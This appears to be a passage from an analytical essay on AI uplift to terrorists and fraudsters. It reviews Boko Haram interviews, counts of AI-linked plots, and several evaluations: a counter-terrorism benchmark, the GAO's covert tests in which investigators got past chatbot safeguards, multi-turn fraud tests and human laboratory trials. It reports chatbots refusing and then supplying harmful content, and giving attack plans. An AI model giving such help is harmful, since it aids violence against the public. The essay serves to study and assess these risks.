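The formula doesn't show whether AI could halve detection, and using AI could instead make detection more likely. Conversations with a commercial chatbot pass through a company's computers, so a plotter who writes to a chatbot instead of a mentor may still be noticed, but by the company. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, urges AI companies to work with police and intelligence agencies to identify accounts that terrorists use.

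Boko Haram doesn't fit the detection argument well. Its factions have camps where foreign trainers could hold repeated sessions, so they already had something like the safe place to experiment that RAND's researchers considered so important. Adopting AI also increased their contact with outsiders, at least at first, because the trainers had to come and teach them. A lone plotter in a European city benefits much more from avoiding contact and has much less room to practise. Evidence from one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

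### When confident advice is wrong

All of this assumes that the advice is good on the whole. An AI system that gives a confident but mistaken diagnosis can lengthen the trial-and-error loop, because the group uses its next attempt to make the wrong repair. The delay depends heavily on how quickly the group abandons bad advice.

Suppose a group working without AI has a 20% chance of success at each attempt, so it needs five attempts on average. With AI, it gets a correct diagnosis four times out of five, which raises the chance to 40%, and a wrong one otherwise, which lowers the chance to 5%. If the group gets a new diagnosis before every attempt, each with the same odds of being right, its overall chance of success per attempt is 33% and the average falls to about three attempts.

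But suppose instead that the group sticks to the first diagnosis it receives. Groups with a correct one need 2.5 attempts on average, and groups with a wrong one need 20. The overall average is

0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 6

This is worse than the five attempts groups need without AI, even though the advice is right 80% of the time and helps most groups.

It is hard to say which case is closer to Boko Haram's. Unlike the websites that Kenney studied in 2010, a chatbot can revise its advice when a user reports that an attempt failed, so errors should not last as long. But former members described strong enthusiasm for AI, and fighters may find it difficult to question advice that a specialist team sends down the chain of command. The AI team also has to hear about the failure, so a group that punishes bad news, as Aum did, could keep following a mistaken answer for a long time.

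### How much can the interviews prove?

Juelich's interviewees were recalling events from some time before, as they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who, according to ADF Magazine, were last involved with the groups in 2024. After a year or more, a person may remember clearly that the group used a chatbot but not whether a particular idea came from the chatbot, a foreign trainer or a friend. The accounts of training sessions also run into 2025, so either some interviewees left after 2024 or part of what they said about the sessions was second-hand.

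The delay also means that people who left in 2024 had used that year's models, which were far less capable than those of late 2026. Their experience may understate what a group could get from AI now, though safeguards have also changed since.

Former members may have had reasons to exaggerate their groups' use of AI. A commander might want his old organisation to seem modern and formidable, or find it easier to talk about AI than about what he did himself. Others may have guessed that a researcher interested in AI would like to hear about it. Some could also have played down their part to avoid incriminating themselves. Any interviews of this sort carry these risks, and they don't mean that Juelich's interviewees lied.

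The people who agreed to talk may also be unrepresentative. "Generally, it is quite hard to get people to talk to you about this," Juelich said in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), and she credited her access to almost a decade of work on the case. That trust probably made the interviews more candid, but those who agreed may still differ from those who refused. Commanders and specialists were also the members most likely to have had access to AI. They can explain how the teams worked, but they may overstate how much the rest of the group relied on those teams.

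The sample excludes fighters who died. If a chatbot's bad advice killed some of them, researchers could still interview members who benefited from the same chatbot, and its advice would look better than it was. In the example above, interviewing only the groups with a correct diagnosis would suggest that AI halves the number of attempts, when on average AI increases it.

Still, the testimony has strengths. Members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, gave broadly similar accounts of AI teams and training, which they are unlikely to have invented independently. Interviews can also reveal activities that leave no trace online, while earlier assessments that relied on militants' public posts had mostly found propaganda. So it's reasonable to believe that the teams existed and that members used AI to troubleshoot problems and review operations.

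The interviews can't establish what the factions would have done without AI, and Juelich doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. The foreign trainers make the comparison especially difficult. HSToday reports that knowledge of AI seems to be moving between groups by the same routes that have long carried weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. A commander who improved after a trainer's visit may have learned from the chatbot, the trainer, or both. Separating the two effects would require information about similar units that had the trainers but not the AI.

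Comparing the same faction before and after it got an AI chatbot would help somewhat in judging the chatbot's effect. But the faction may get better only because it has had more practice, or appear to get worse because the army it is fighting has adapted.

### Efficiency or transformation?

Many terrorism researchers think that AI will make militant groups more efficient without transforming what they can do. Byman and Subrahmanian make a version of this argument for CSIS, without mentioning Juelich's study. They describe terrorist groups as conservative organisations that prefer cheap methods they know will work, because failure can be fatal to the group. A group considering a new method has to compare it with guns and several types of bomb, which together accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

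On this view, most of what a chatbot offers was already available, and AI mainly finds and organises it faster. Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with lower-level actors becoming modestly more competent and no surge of highly sophisticated attacks. They also repeat a complaint that much of the alarm about AI and terrorism rests on imagined worst cases rather than on anything terrorists are known to have done. In an article published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Broekaret and Clarke write that innovation changes how a terrorist group functions but needn't make it more effective. This applies directly to Boko Haram's AI teams.

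One of CSIS's own examples shows how hard it is to answer the question from individual cases. Indian investigators reportedly say that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn. His use of ChatGPT doesn't show how much it added, because he might have been able to learn enough from the videos alone.

Juelich's study is a good answer to the complaint about speculation, since her interviewees described what their group had done. She told AFP that terrorist groups had adopted AI much faster and more systematically than researchers had thought. But rapid adoption doesn't prove a large effect. Many companies have adopted software that made little difference to their work, and militant groups can presumably do the same.

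Brobst replies in Breaking Defense that many terrorist attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, so easier access to information could make ordinary attacks deadlier. He also argues that information can be harmful even if it is already public, because people are more likely to use what they can get easily. This is a sensible point about beginners, who may give up before they find the right page. His historical evidence is less convincing. He compares pairs of past attacks and attributes the difference in deaths largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, but in one pair the deadlier attackers had learned partly from military training, which a chatbot can't give.

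The distinction between efficiency and transformation is also less clear than it sounds. In the 40-week example, AI gave the group no knowledge that it couldn't have worked out for itself, but saving five weeks per attempt raised the chance of success from 59% to 83%. With unlimited time, the same saving would only have made the group succeed sooner. Sceptics are right that efficiency often changes little, but it can determine whether a group succeeds at all if the group may soon be arrested or is running out of members.

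Byman and Subrahmanian accept something close to this. They write that small improvements still matter where a capable group is already carrying out many attacks, which fairly describes Boko Haram. In December 2026, Byman went further in an editor's note to Juelich's article in *Lawfare*, writing that the group had used AI to make itself more deadly. Former members did say so, but the study did not establish it as a measured result.

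There is also evidence of AI use outside Nigeria. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorists' use of technology, had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. They include violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism.

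In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague published the results of a narrower search in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. It found at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. The paper's opening example is a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI. The two counts don't conflict, because they cover different places and kinds of violence.

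Neither figure measures how many of the plots would have failed, or taken longer, without AI. If a death is "linked" to a case in which the attacker used a chatbot, the chatbot didn't necessarily help cause it. The counts probably miss some cases, because a plotter's use of AI usually becomes public only after an arrest or an attack. They will also tend to grow as chatbots become as common as search engines, whether or not chatbots make attackers more capable.

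## What can a test of single answers show?

Evaluators can learn what a chatbot would tell the next person who asks by questioning it themselves, which a count of plots involving chatbots can't show. The organisation that counted more than 30 cases also questioned chatbots on a large scale in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to many models to compare their scores.

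Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the statement that launched the benchmark in July, calls it the first AI test built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse. It argues that governments' reviews of new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. But GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 lists extremism among the kinds of forbidden content the company tests for, and that Anthropic used extremism as a red-teaming scenario for two of its models. Neither company defines extremism in those documents, so outsiders can't tell whether they tested for the same thing.

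### One question, one reply

The pilot covered 27 models. Twenty-three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and four were available only through their developers' services. The testers listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and asked the models about 26 of them. They asked each model each question once, in English, and did not follow up or try again after a refusal. They graded nearly 2,500 replies.

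The testers asked each question in three versions, which differed only in whether the user stated a harmful intention, a harmless one or none. An automated agent also ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a similar time. The testers then graded how far the model's reply went beyond this publicly available information.

Comparing a chatbot's replies with search results is a reasonable response to the objection that everything a chatbot says is already online. But it compares texts instead of people, so it doesn't measure uplift. A reply can contain more than a search would find and still not help a beginner.

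The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of replies, the model began by refusing but then supplied the content, so an evaluator who checked only the opening words would have counted those replies as safe. Around a third of all replies gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Assuming the full refusals gave no such help, about three quarters of the other replies did.

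Two of the 27 models were modified copies whose safety training had been removed by other people, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two models account for little of the overall result. If every model answered the same number of questions and all the compliant replies from these two counted as usable help, leaving them out would lower the overall figure from about 33% to about 28%.

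However, someone intent on harm can try several models and keep the most helpful one, so the average doesn't describe what a real attacker would encounter. Most ordinary users rely on a handful of popular products, which made up little of the sample. Tech Against Terrorism ranked Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, and found that whether a model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was.

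The figures for individual models are fairly imprecise. The 27 models gave 2,500 replies, or about 92 each. A rate of 33% from 92 independent replies has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Comparisons between topics need similar caution. The models refused questions about explosives around 80% of the time but questions about some other weapons about a third of the time. Each model gave 92 replies, covering 26 topics and three versions of each question. If the testers spread their questions evenly, that is little more than one underlying question per topic, so some of the gap could come from which questions they chose.

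### Knowledge, willingness and practical effect

A score like "a third of replies gave usable help" depends on what information the model can provide and how often it answers instead of refusing. Neither guarantees a practical effect, which also requires that the help works when somebody acts on it.

The pilot's clearest evidence about willingness comes from asking each question in three versions. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user stated a harmless one, although the technical content was the same. A model's knowledge doesn't change with the user's stated purpose, so the difference must come from willingness.

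The right rate is less clear. A model usually can't check a stated purpose, and some people ask about terrorism for legitimate work. Refusing everyone who asks would make the model safer in one respect but much less useful to people who study or prevent attacks.

Two models can give useful help equally often but pose very different risks if somebody later removes their safeguards, so it helps to measure knowledge and willingness separately. Suppose model A knows a useful answer to 80% of an evaluator's questions and is willing to answer 40% of them, while model B knows a useful answer to 40% and is willing to answer 80%. If knowledge and willingness are independent, both models give useful help on 32% of the questions. Without safeguards, A would give useful help on 80% and B on only 40%.

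A refusal rate can also mislead because it doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. One model might refuse 95 questions out of 100 and give expert help on the other five, while another refuses 60 and answers 40 with material found in any encyclopedia. The first model would look safer by refusal rate. Tech Against Terrorism writes that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating" and that the severity of the help matters more than how often a model declines.

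For practical effect, write r for the share of useful replies that would help a particular user to complete the task. In the example, the share of questions that lead to practical help is then

0.32 × r

The value of r might be close to 1 for a task that is mostly reading and writing, and close to 0 for one that depends on practised manual skill or scarce materials. The pilot didn't measure r for anyone.

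### A lower bound on what?

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results "a deliberately conservative floor" and says the real-world risk is higher. It gives three reasons: the test used single questions, was only in English, and covered only a fraction of the known kinds of misuse.

Tests of single questions give a lower bound on a model's willingness to help. A user can ask again after a refusal and stop after a usable reply, so the chance of getting at least one usable reply can't fall with more attempts. Tests over longer conversations can measure how much it rises.

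The other two reasons are weaker. Models might refuse less often in other languages, but they might also answer less accurately. The 124 or so untested kinds of misuse could have higher or lower rates than the 26 that the testers chose, so a third isn't necessarily a minimum for the whole list. It isn't a minimum even for the questions they asked if the testers counted too many replies as usable.

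None of this gives a lower bound on harm, because nobody tried the answers. If r is zero for some task and user, a third of replies can look useful without helping that user. Wrong advice could even set the user back, as it did in the earlier example of a group that stuck to its first diagnosis.

The testers checked the accuracy of replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one reply that went beyond public information, and nine gave some content that the testers judged both accurate and detailed enough to act on. This is good evidence that some of the help was correct. But the testers were judging only the text of the replies, and more models will give at least one such reply as the number of questions grows.

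The benchmark's designers reply that sceptics picture a model disclosing one decisive piece of information, when it can also help in small ways, such as by correcting a misunderstanding or encouraging someone who is hesitating. Over a long exchange, this help could add up. That is plausible, especially for people acting alone, and it would mean that a score for technical content misses part of the danger. But a test with one reply per question can't measure this effect, so the possibility makes estimates of harm more uncertain without raising the minimum estimate.

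### The US government's covert tests

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was publicly released on 18 November. It describes covert tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. GAO chose these four because they were the most used, and it didn't tell the developers beforehand. It randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Investigators kept asking until they had a whole plan. The report doesn't disclose which platform produced which plan.

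All four produced a plan in under 12 hours. In every case the investigators triggered safeguards, such as refusals, deleted information or a suspended account, but got past them with commonly known techniques. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed most of this.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports a disagreement about how to judge the results of more than 300 of GAO's prompts. One company said that a third of the replies were benign answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, answered that the investigators had got what they were after, so the safeguards hadn't worked.

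Both descriptions can be accurate, because the company was counting replies and Walsh was counting completed plans. An investigator who needs only a few useful replies can tolerate hundreds of failures, particularly when each one takes a minute or two of typing.

GAO also did more than the benchmark to check whether the help would work. Its investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised them on which parts of the plans they could safely validate. The people they consulted included the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). FedScoop reports that the experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

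The experts are much better judges than a grader with a list of search results, but they may fill a plan's gaps from experience without noticing, which a beginner can't do. Their confirmation supports the claim that the plans were technically sound, but it doesn't show that the person who typed the prompts could have carried them out.

GAO concluded that its investigators could have caused grave harm had they been malicious and carried out the plans. Carrying out a plan includes most of the steps that defeated the groups in Kenney's and RAND's research, such as getting materials, practising and avoiding arrest. Both bomb plans did include advice on avoiding the attention of law enforcement, ABC News reports, but it is harder to check whether that advice would have worked than whether an explosive would detonate.

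GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new but says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. This uplift in speed is believable, but GAO didn't measure it, because the tests had no comparison group planning the same attacks without AI. Saving a few weeks on planning also matters less if the plotter then needs a year to build and practise.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. Anthropic added that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. It also objected to comparing the models with one another, according to FedScoop. That objection is reasonable because GAO tested each platform once, on one scenario, so a difference between two platforms could easily come from luck or from the task. The main finding doesn't depend on any comparison, because a single success shows that an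 investigator could get past a platform's safeguards.

### Questions written by experts

Other single-answer tests mostly measure knowledge. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators published in April 2025. Virologists wrote its 322 questions, which cover practical laboratory problems, and many include images. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model answering must select all the correct ones and no others. With five statements there are 2⁵ = 32 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options.

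Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities averaged about 22%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, got about 44%. A journalist could truthfully report either that o3 scored twice as well as the experts or that it got more than half the questions wrong.

Models have improved considerably since then. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that models first reached the expert baseline on the institute's own open-ended questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. In its tests of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, models were up to 90% better than experts. Both figures are relative and describe the best results, so if experts scored 40% on the open-ended questions, the best model score would be 64%. The figures also predate the models of late 2026, which probably do better.

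Troubleshooting questions are closer to the process of trial, error and correction than requests for instructions are. They describe a failed experiment and ask for the cause, a kind of diagnosis that militant groups found very difficult. But as with the written questions about bread, whoever wrote the question has already picked out the relevant details.

There is some evidence that models' written advice can work in a laboratory. AISI reports that in late 2024 models began to write experimental protocols that experts judged accurate, and that people have since shown such protocols to be feasible in practice. A novice may still fail with a protocol that works for a trained person, and a laboratory trial has since tested how far high benchmark scores carry over to beginners' work.

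The institute also measures safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. It found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, at least for some kinds of malicious request. Two such models could refuse the same share of single questions, and a benchmark that recorded only first replies would then rate them equally safe.

### Cheap, broad and repeatable

Despite these gaps, evaluators often use single-answer tests, mainly because they are fast. By the time a trial with human participants ends, the developer may have replaced the model. Tech Against Terrorism had results for more than 130 AI systems by October 2026, about three months after its pilot. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the testers used hundreds of prompts and that 60% of the systems failed.

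The 60% is a share of systems, while the pilot's "around a third" is a share of replies. A system could fail overall after giving bad replies to only a few questions, so the higher figure doesn't mean that models had become more dangerous since July.

Single-answer tests can also cover many topics. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) describes a set of 43,090 test questions in seven categories of hazard, which its developers used on more than a dozen models. They generated the questions from templates, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Still, nobody could run a laboratory trial or a 12-hour covert test for even a hundredth as many questions. This breadth helps evaluators find neglected topics. In the pilot, for example, models refused to discuss some weapons much less often than explosives.

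The other big advantage is that an evaluator can repeat the same questions after every update and notice if refusals suddenly fall, even without knowing how that affects actual harm. The companies say they have improved since GAO's tests, which would be easier to check if GAO had used a fixed set of questions. Evaluators can also change one detail and hold everything else constant, as the pilot did with stated intentions. That comparison would be much harder with human participants, who remember the first version of a question when they see the second.

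Reusing the same questions can make a model's score improve more than its behaviour. Developers who learn the questions can train a model to refuse those and little else, and questions that appear online may end up in training data by accident. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some questions secret, but outsiders then have to take more of the result on trust.

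## What do tests with many turns add?

A benchmark built on what Tech Against Terrorism calls "simple, single-shot questions" ends each exchange after one reply. Evaluators use the term "multi-turn" for three quite different kinds of test that continue past the first reply. In a scripted conversation, the evaluators write every message in advance and send them all, whatever the model replies. In an adaptive conversation, a person or another AI system reads each reply before choosing the next message. In a trial with participants, people work on a task with AI models for hours, and the evaluators score the people's work instead of the models' replies.

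A scripted conversation barely counts as multi-turn, because the model's replies can't change the messages that follow. But it makes models easy to compare, since they all get the same test. An adaptive conversation better shows how far a persistent user could get, though the result depends on who plays the user. Measuring uplift requires a trial with a comparison group.

### Scripted conversations about fraud

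*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful scripted tests, built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The test covers romance scams, in which a criminal fakes a relationship and then asks for money; CEO impersonation, in which an employee sends money to someone posing as the boss; and identity theft. Mai and colleagues chose these crimes partly because they are common and expensive. Romance fraud alone costs people in the UK about £106 million a year.

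One test with many turns divides a fraud into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. The stages are based on fraud law and records of past incidents. Each stage has a first request and a follow-up that asks for more detail, so a conversation has 12 messages. The test has versions for criminals with different levels of skill, and each version has one script that states a criminal purpose and another that gives a legitimate-sounding reason for wanting the same information. Law enforcement partners and policy officials who knew about fraud checked the scenarios and helped write the scoring rules.

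The full test had 1,674 conversations with 14 models, or 20,088 exchanges. An AI model graded each reply from 1 to 6 on two scales, in light of the earlier conversation. On the actionability scale, 1 is a refusal and 4 is material that a criminal could use immediately. On the information access scale, 2 is no better than a basic web search and 4 is detailed guidance that includes troubleshooting. The AI grader agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another on information access, and somewhat less well on actionability.

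Most replies scored low. On actionability, 88.5% got a 1 or a 2, and 5.6% got a 4 or more. On information access, 67.5% got a 1 or a 2, and 7.5% got a 4 or more. With so many replies, the margins of error are a fraction of a percentage point, but they don't account for how results might differ for other kinds of fraud.

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave fairly minimal help unless someone made an extensive effort to get around their safeguards. That is a fair description of the actionability scores but a more generous one of the information scores, since about a third of replies scored at least 3, meaning they organised information more efficiently than a person could by hand. Tech Against Terrorism found usable help beyond a web search in about the same share of replies, but considered that alarming. The two tests used different topics and scoring rules, so the similar figures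 may be a coincidence.

The comparison with a web search is also weaker than it sounds, because nobody ran the searches. According to the full paper, experts judged what a search would have found, though Mai and colleagues refer to "a standard web search baseline" on the institute's website.

The choice of model affected actionability more than any other factor. Two models whose safety training had been removed by third parties gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of replies, four times the overall rate. They gave detailed information in 10.7% of replies, only slightly above average. Both were fairly small, so they may have been willing to answer without knowing very much. The stated purpose also had a large effect, as it did in the terrorism benchmark. Replies to the legitimate-sounding scripts scored 0.86 points higher on actionability and 1.20 points higher on information. The criminal's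 supposed skill made little difference.

### How help adds up

These rates are for single replies, but someone planning a fraud can collect many replies. If 5.6% of replies are ready to use and each reply is independent of the others, a conversation with 12 replies has about a 50% chance of containing at least one ready-to-use reply. The chance of at least one for each of the six stages is about two in a million.

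Real replies aren't independent, because a model that helps with one stage is more likely to help with the next. So fewer than half of the conversations probably contain a ready-to-use reply, while complete sets are probably much more common than two in a million. The rate per reply can be the same whether all the models in a group help occasionally or one model helps from start to finish, but the second group is much more useful to a criminal.

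Counting whole conversations avoids this problem. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, ran 420 conversations designed to get harmful content from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. In 145 of them (35%), the product generated the content in full. The rate ranged from 1 in 60 conversations with a Claude model to two thirds of those with the Gemini app. The categories of harm come from a Canadian bill and include self-harm, so the 35% doesn't measure only misuse.

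Steel and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's public app produced harmful content in 38% of conversations, compared with 62% for its developer interface. The app was mostly running a different, smaller model, so they couldn't tell whether the difference came from the model or from extra safeguards. An evaluator who tests only the developer interface may be testing a system that most users never encounter.

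### Does a model keep refusing?

In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a simpler test that followed a fixed sequence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys and took ten popular chatbots through 18 scenarios involving school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Android Authority reports that the conversations gradually moved from signs of mental distress to questions about targets, tactics and weapons.

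IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the testers collected 720 replies and published the results in March 2026. On average, the chatbots gave what the testers called "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence 12% of the time. But Perplexity helped in every reply and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%. Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced newer models since the tests.

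This 75% and the 5.6% in the fraud test measure different things, so they don't show that chatbots are 13 times more helpful to attackers than to fraudsters. The fraud figure counts only material that is ready to use. A map of a public place is actionable too, but anyone can find one without AI. Gizmodo described the findings as "limited in their scope and statistical rigor", though still worrying.

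Many practical questions are harmless unless the same user has just talked about hurting people. If an evaluator asks such a question on its own, a helpful reply is usually right. Asking it at the end of a conversation about violence tests whether the model takes the earlier messages into account, which a single question can't do.

A long conversation can also show whether a model stays cautious. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, collected about 1,800 replies from ten systems to users who expressed extremist or conspiratorial ideas. Among mainstream systems, the average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. Safeguards may weaken over time, but the users' later messages also differed from the earlier ones, which could explain some of the rise. The study tested whether systems encourage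 extremist beliefs, and models may behave differently when someone asks for help with an attack.

Dukić and colleagues also found that models tended to stick with the style of response they had started with. If that holds for misuse, the first few replies could be a better guide to the rest of the conversation than expected, and single-answer tests would miss less by stopping early. The fraud test offers a small counterexample, in which one model responded differently to the same message in two runs. It refused in the first because the conversation so far suggested malicious intent, but in the second it supplied technical details while noting that they could be misused. Evaluators therefore need to repeat whole conversations to learn how reliable a refusal is.

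### When the next message depends on the reply

Because the follow-up is scripted, it remains a request for more detail even when the model has refused the first request, whereas a real user would ask something else. Even so, Mai and colleagues found while developing their test that sending two messages per stage drew more detailed replies and fewer refusals than sending one.

*FUSE* tests models on chemical and biological topics with an AI agent that plays the adversary and adapts each message to the model's earlier replies. The framework separately scores how well a model resists the adversary, how much it knows, and how severe its content is when it complies. Among 12 commercial models, those with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant ones didn't produce milder content when they complied. The three measures correlated only weakly to moderately, so an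 evaluator can't use one in place of the others.

Newer models weren't uniformly safer. Across models released over 41 months, knowledge rose within every family, but resistance changed differently from one family to another. The severity of what models produced after complying varied by no more than 8.6 points on a 100-point scale.

Adaptive tests are harder to interpret than scripted ones. No two models face exactly the same conversation, and a model may score well because the agent playing the adversary did it badly. The agent may also be more skilled than the person it represents. In *FUSE*, the agent's messages draw on material that experts prepared, so the results apply to a novice with good help. Grading is also a problem, because the AI judge scored models about 24 points higher than human experts did for resistance and 18 points higher for harm. *FUSE* therefore uses the judge's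 scores to rank models, not to estimate absolute risk.

The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests were also adaptive, with human investigators in place of the agent, but they had no comparison group.

### Beginners with hours to spend

Zhang and colleagues did include a comparison group. Their trial had 57 participants, all with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. It used eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks. Each typically did one task, either with AI or with only the internet. The time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest task.

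Participants with AI could use several leading models from the first half of 2025 and compare the models' answers. Participants without AI could search the web but had to avoid AI-generated search summaries. After a statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI.

Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The internet-only group was right about 5% of the time, which is odds of about 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or an accuracy of about 18%. People with AI were therefore right roughly three and a half times as often. If the internet-only accuracy is exactly 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%, so the effect is large but its exact size is uncertain.

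Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for beginners without AI, who did hardly better than guessing. Some of the advantage over experts may have come from extra time, because the beginners had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30.

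On some question sets, models working alone scored much higher than the people using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, beginners with AI scored 25.3% and models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 42.2% and 60.5%. About 83% of the participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Someone who doesn't know the subject can easily replace a correct answer with a wrong one while checking it.

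On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, people with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. The gap could also be explained by a few participants finding some of the questions online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on this set early. The set also had only 18 questions, and one participant attempted each.

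AI gave no measurable benefit on the 13-hour virology task, which should have been the best demonstration of what a long interaction adds. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance with only 15 participants. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody needed AI to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI can't help with long tasks, but it fits the idea that AI adds less once a person already has a good source.

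### Clarification and correction

The trial shows how help builds up over time more directly than the conversations with simulated users do. Participants recorded their best guess every 30 minutes. The scores of participants with AI improved over the session on most sets of tasks, while the scores of those with only the internet stayed largely flat. A test that scored only the first reply would have missed this improvement.

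The cause of the improvement is less clear. Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, and only 12% named detecting errors. Zhang and colleagues used an AI system to look for patterns in participants' written responses and estimated that AI raised the share of responses containing a major correction by 37 percentage points. They suggest that correction may account for more of the benefit than explanation does. That would matter to anyone who thinks of misuse as a learning loop, but the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 6 to 67 points. It is also hard to reconcile with the raw counts, in which only 17% of participants with AI ever made a major correction.

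The paper's summary states that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information, but in the detailed results this figure covers everyone who gave no indication of difficulty, including people who never mentioned the subject. About a quarter recorded at least one refusal. Refusals evidently didn't stop most people from working, but the trial can't show how many participants tried to get past a safeguard and how many never encountered one.

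### Hours of conversation without an attempt

None of these tests includes the result of a real attempt at the harmful task. An amateur baker could exchange 12 messages with a chatbot about sourdough and learn what an unfamiliar word in the recipe means. The baker could also mention planning to use hot water and learn why that would be a mistake. Both answers make the first loaf more likely to succeed. But the baker still won't mention that the kitchen is cold, because nothing has gone wrong yet to suggest it matters.

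Using scripts written in advance limits what a test can show about troubleshooting. The fraud test gives high marks for troubleshooting advice, and one of its stages covers how criminals adapt after earlier attempts. But the writers had already chosen any failure and its relevant details before the conversation began, as in a written troubleshooting question. In practice, a fraudster whose messages go unanswered may not know whether the victim became suspicious, a filter blocked the messages or nobody read them.

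An adaptive test has a similar gap. The agent in *FUSE* can react to a refusal or a vague reply, but it has no real-world results to report, and the framework explicitly excludes physical execution. If a model gives a confident answer that is wrong in practice, more questions may produce a longer, more consistent version of the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty with the written questions. Session staff didn't have the answers to most question sets, so they couldn't have told participants when a guess was wrong. Participants who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. In a laboratory, some of those wrong answers would have led to a failed experiment, which would have given participants something new to ask about.

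## Does AI help beginners succeed at laboratory practice?

In a laboratory, a failed experiment often shows beginners that an answer was wrong. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 beginners eight weeks of laboratory work and let about half of them use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. This trial comes closest of those published to testing the whole loop of trial, error and correction, because participants saw their own failures and those with AI could ask a model about them.

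AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the main sequence of tasks. Only nine people completed it, which is too few to rule out a substantial benefit or disadvantage. AI probably did help with some of the steps.

### Eight weeks with little guidance

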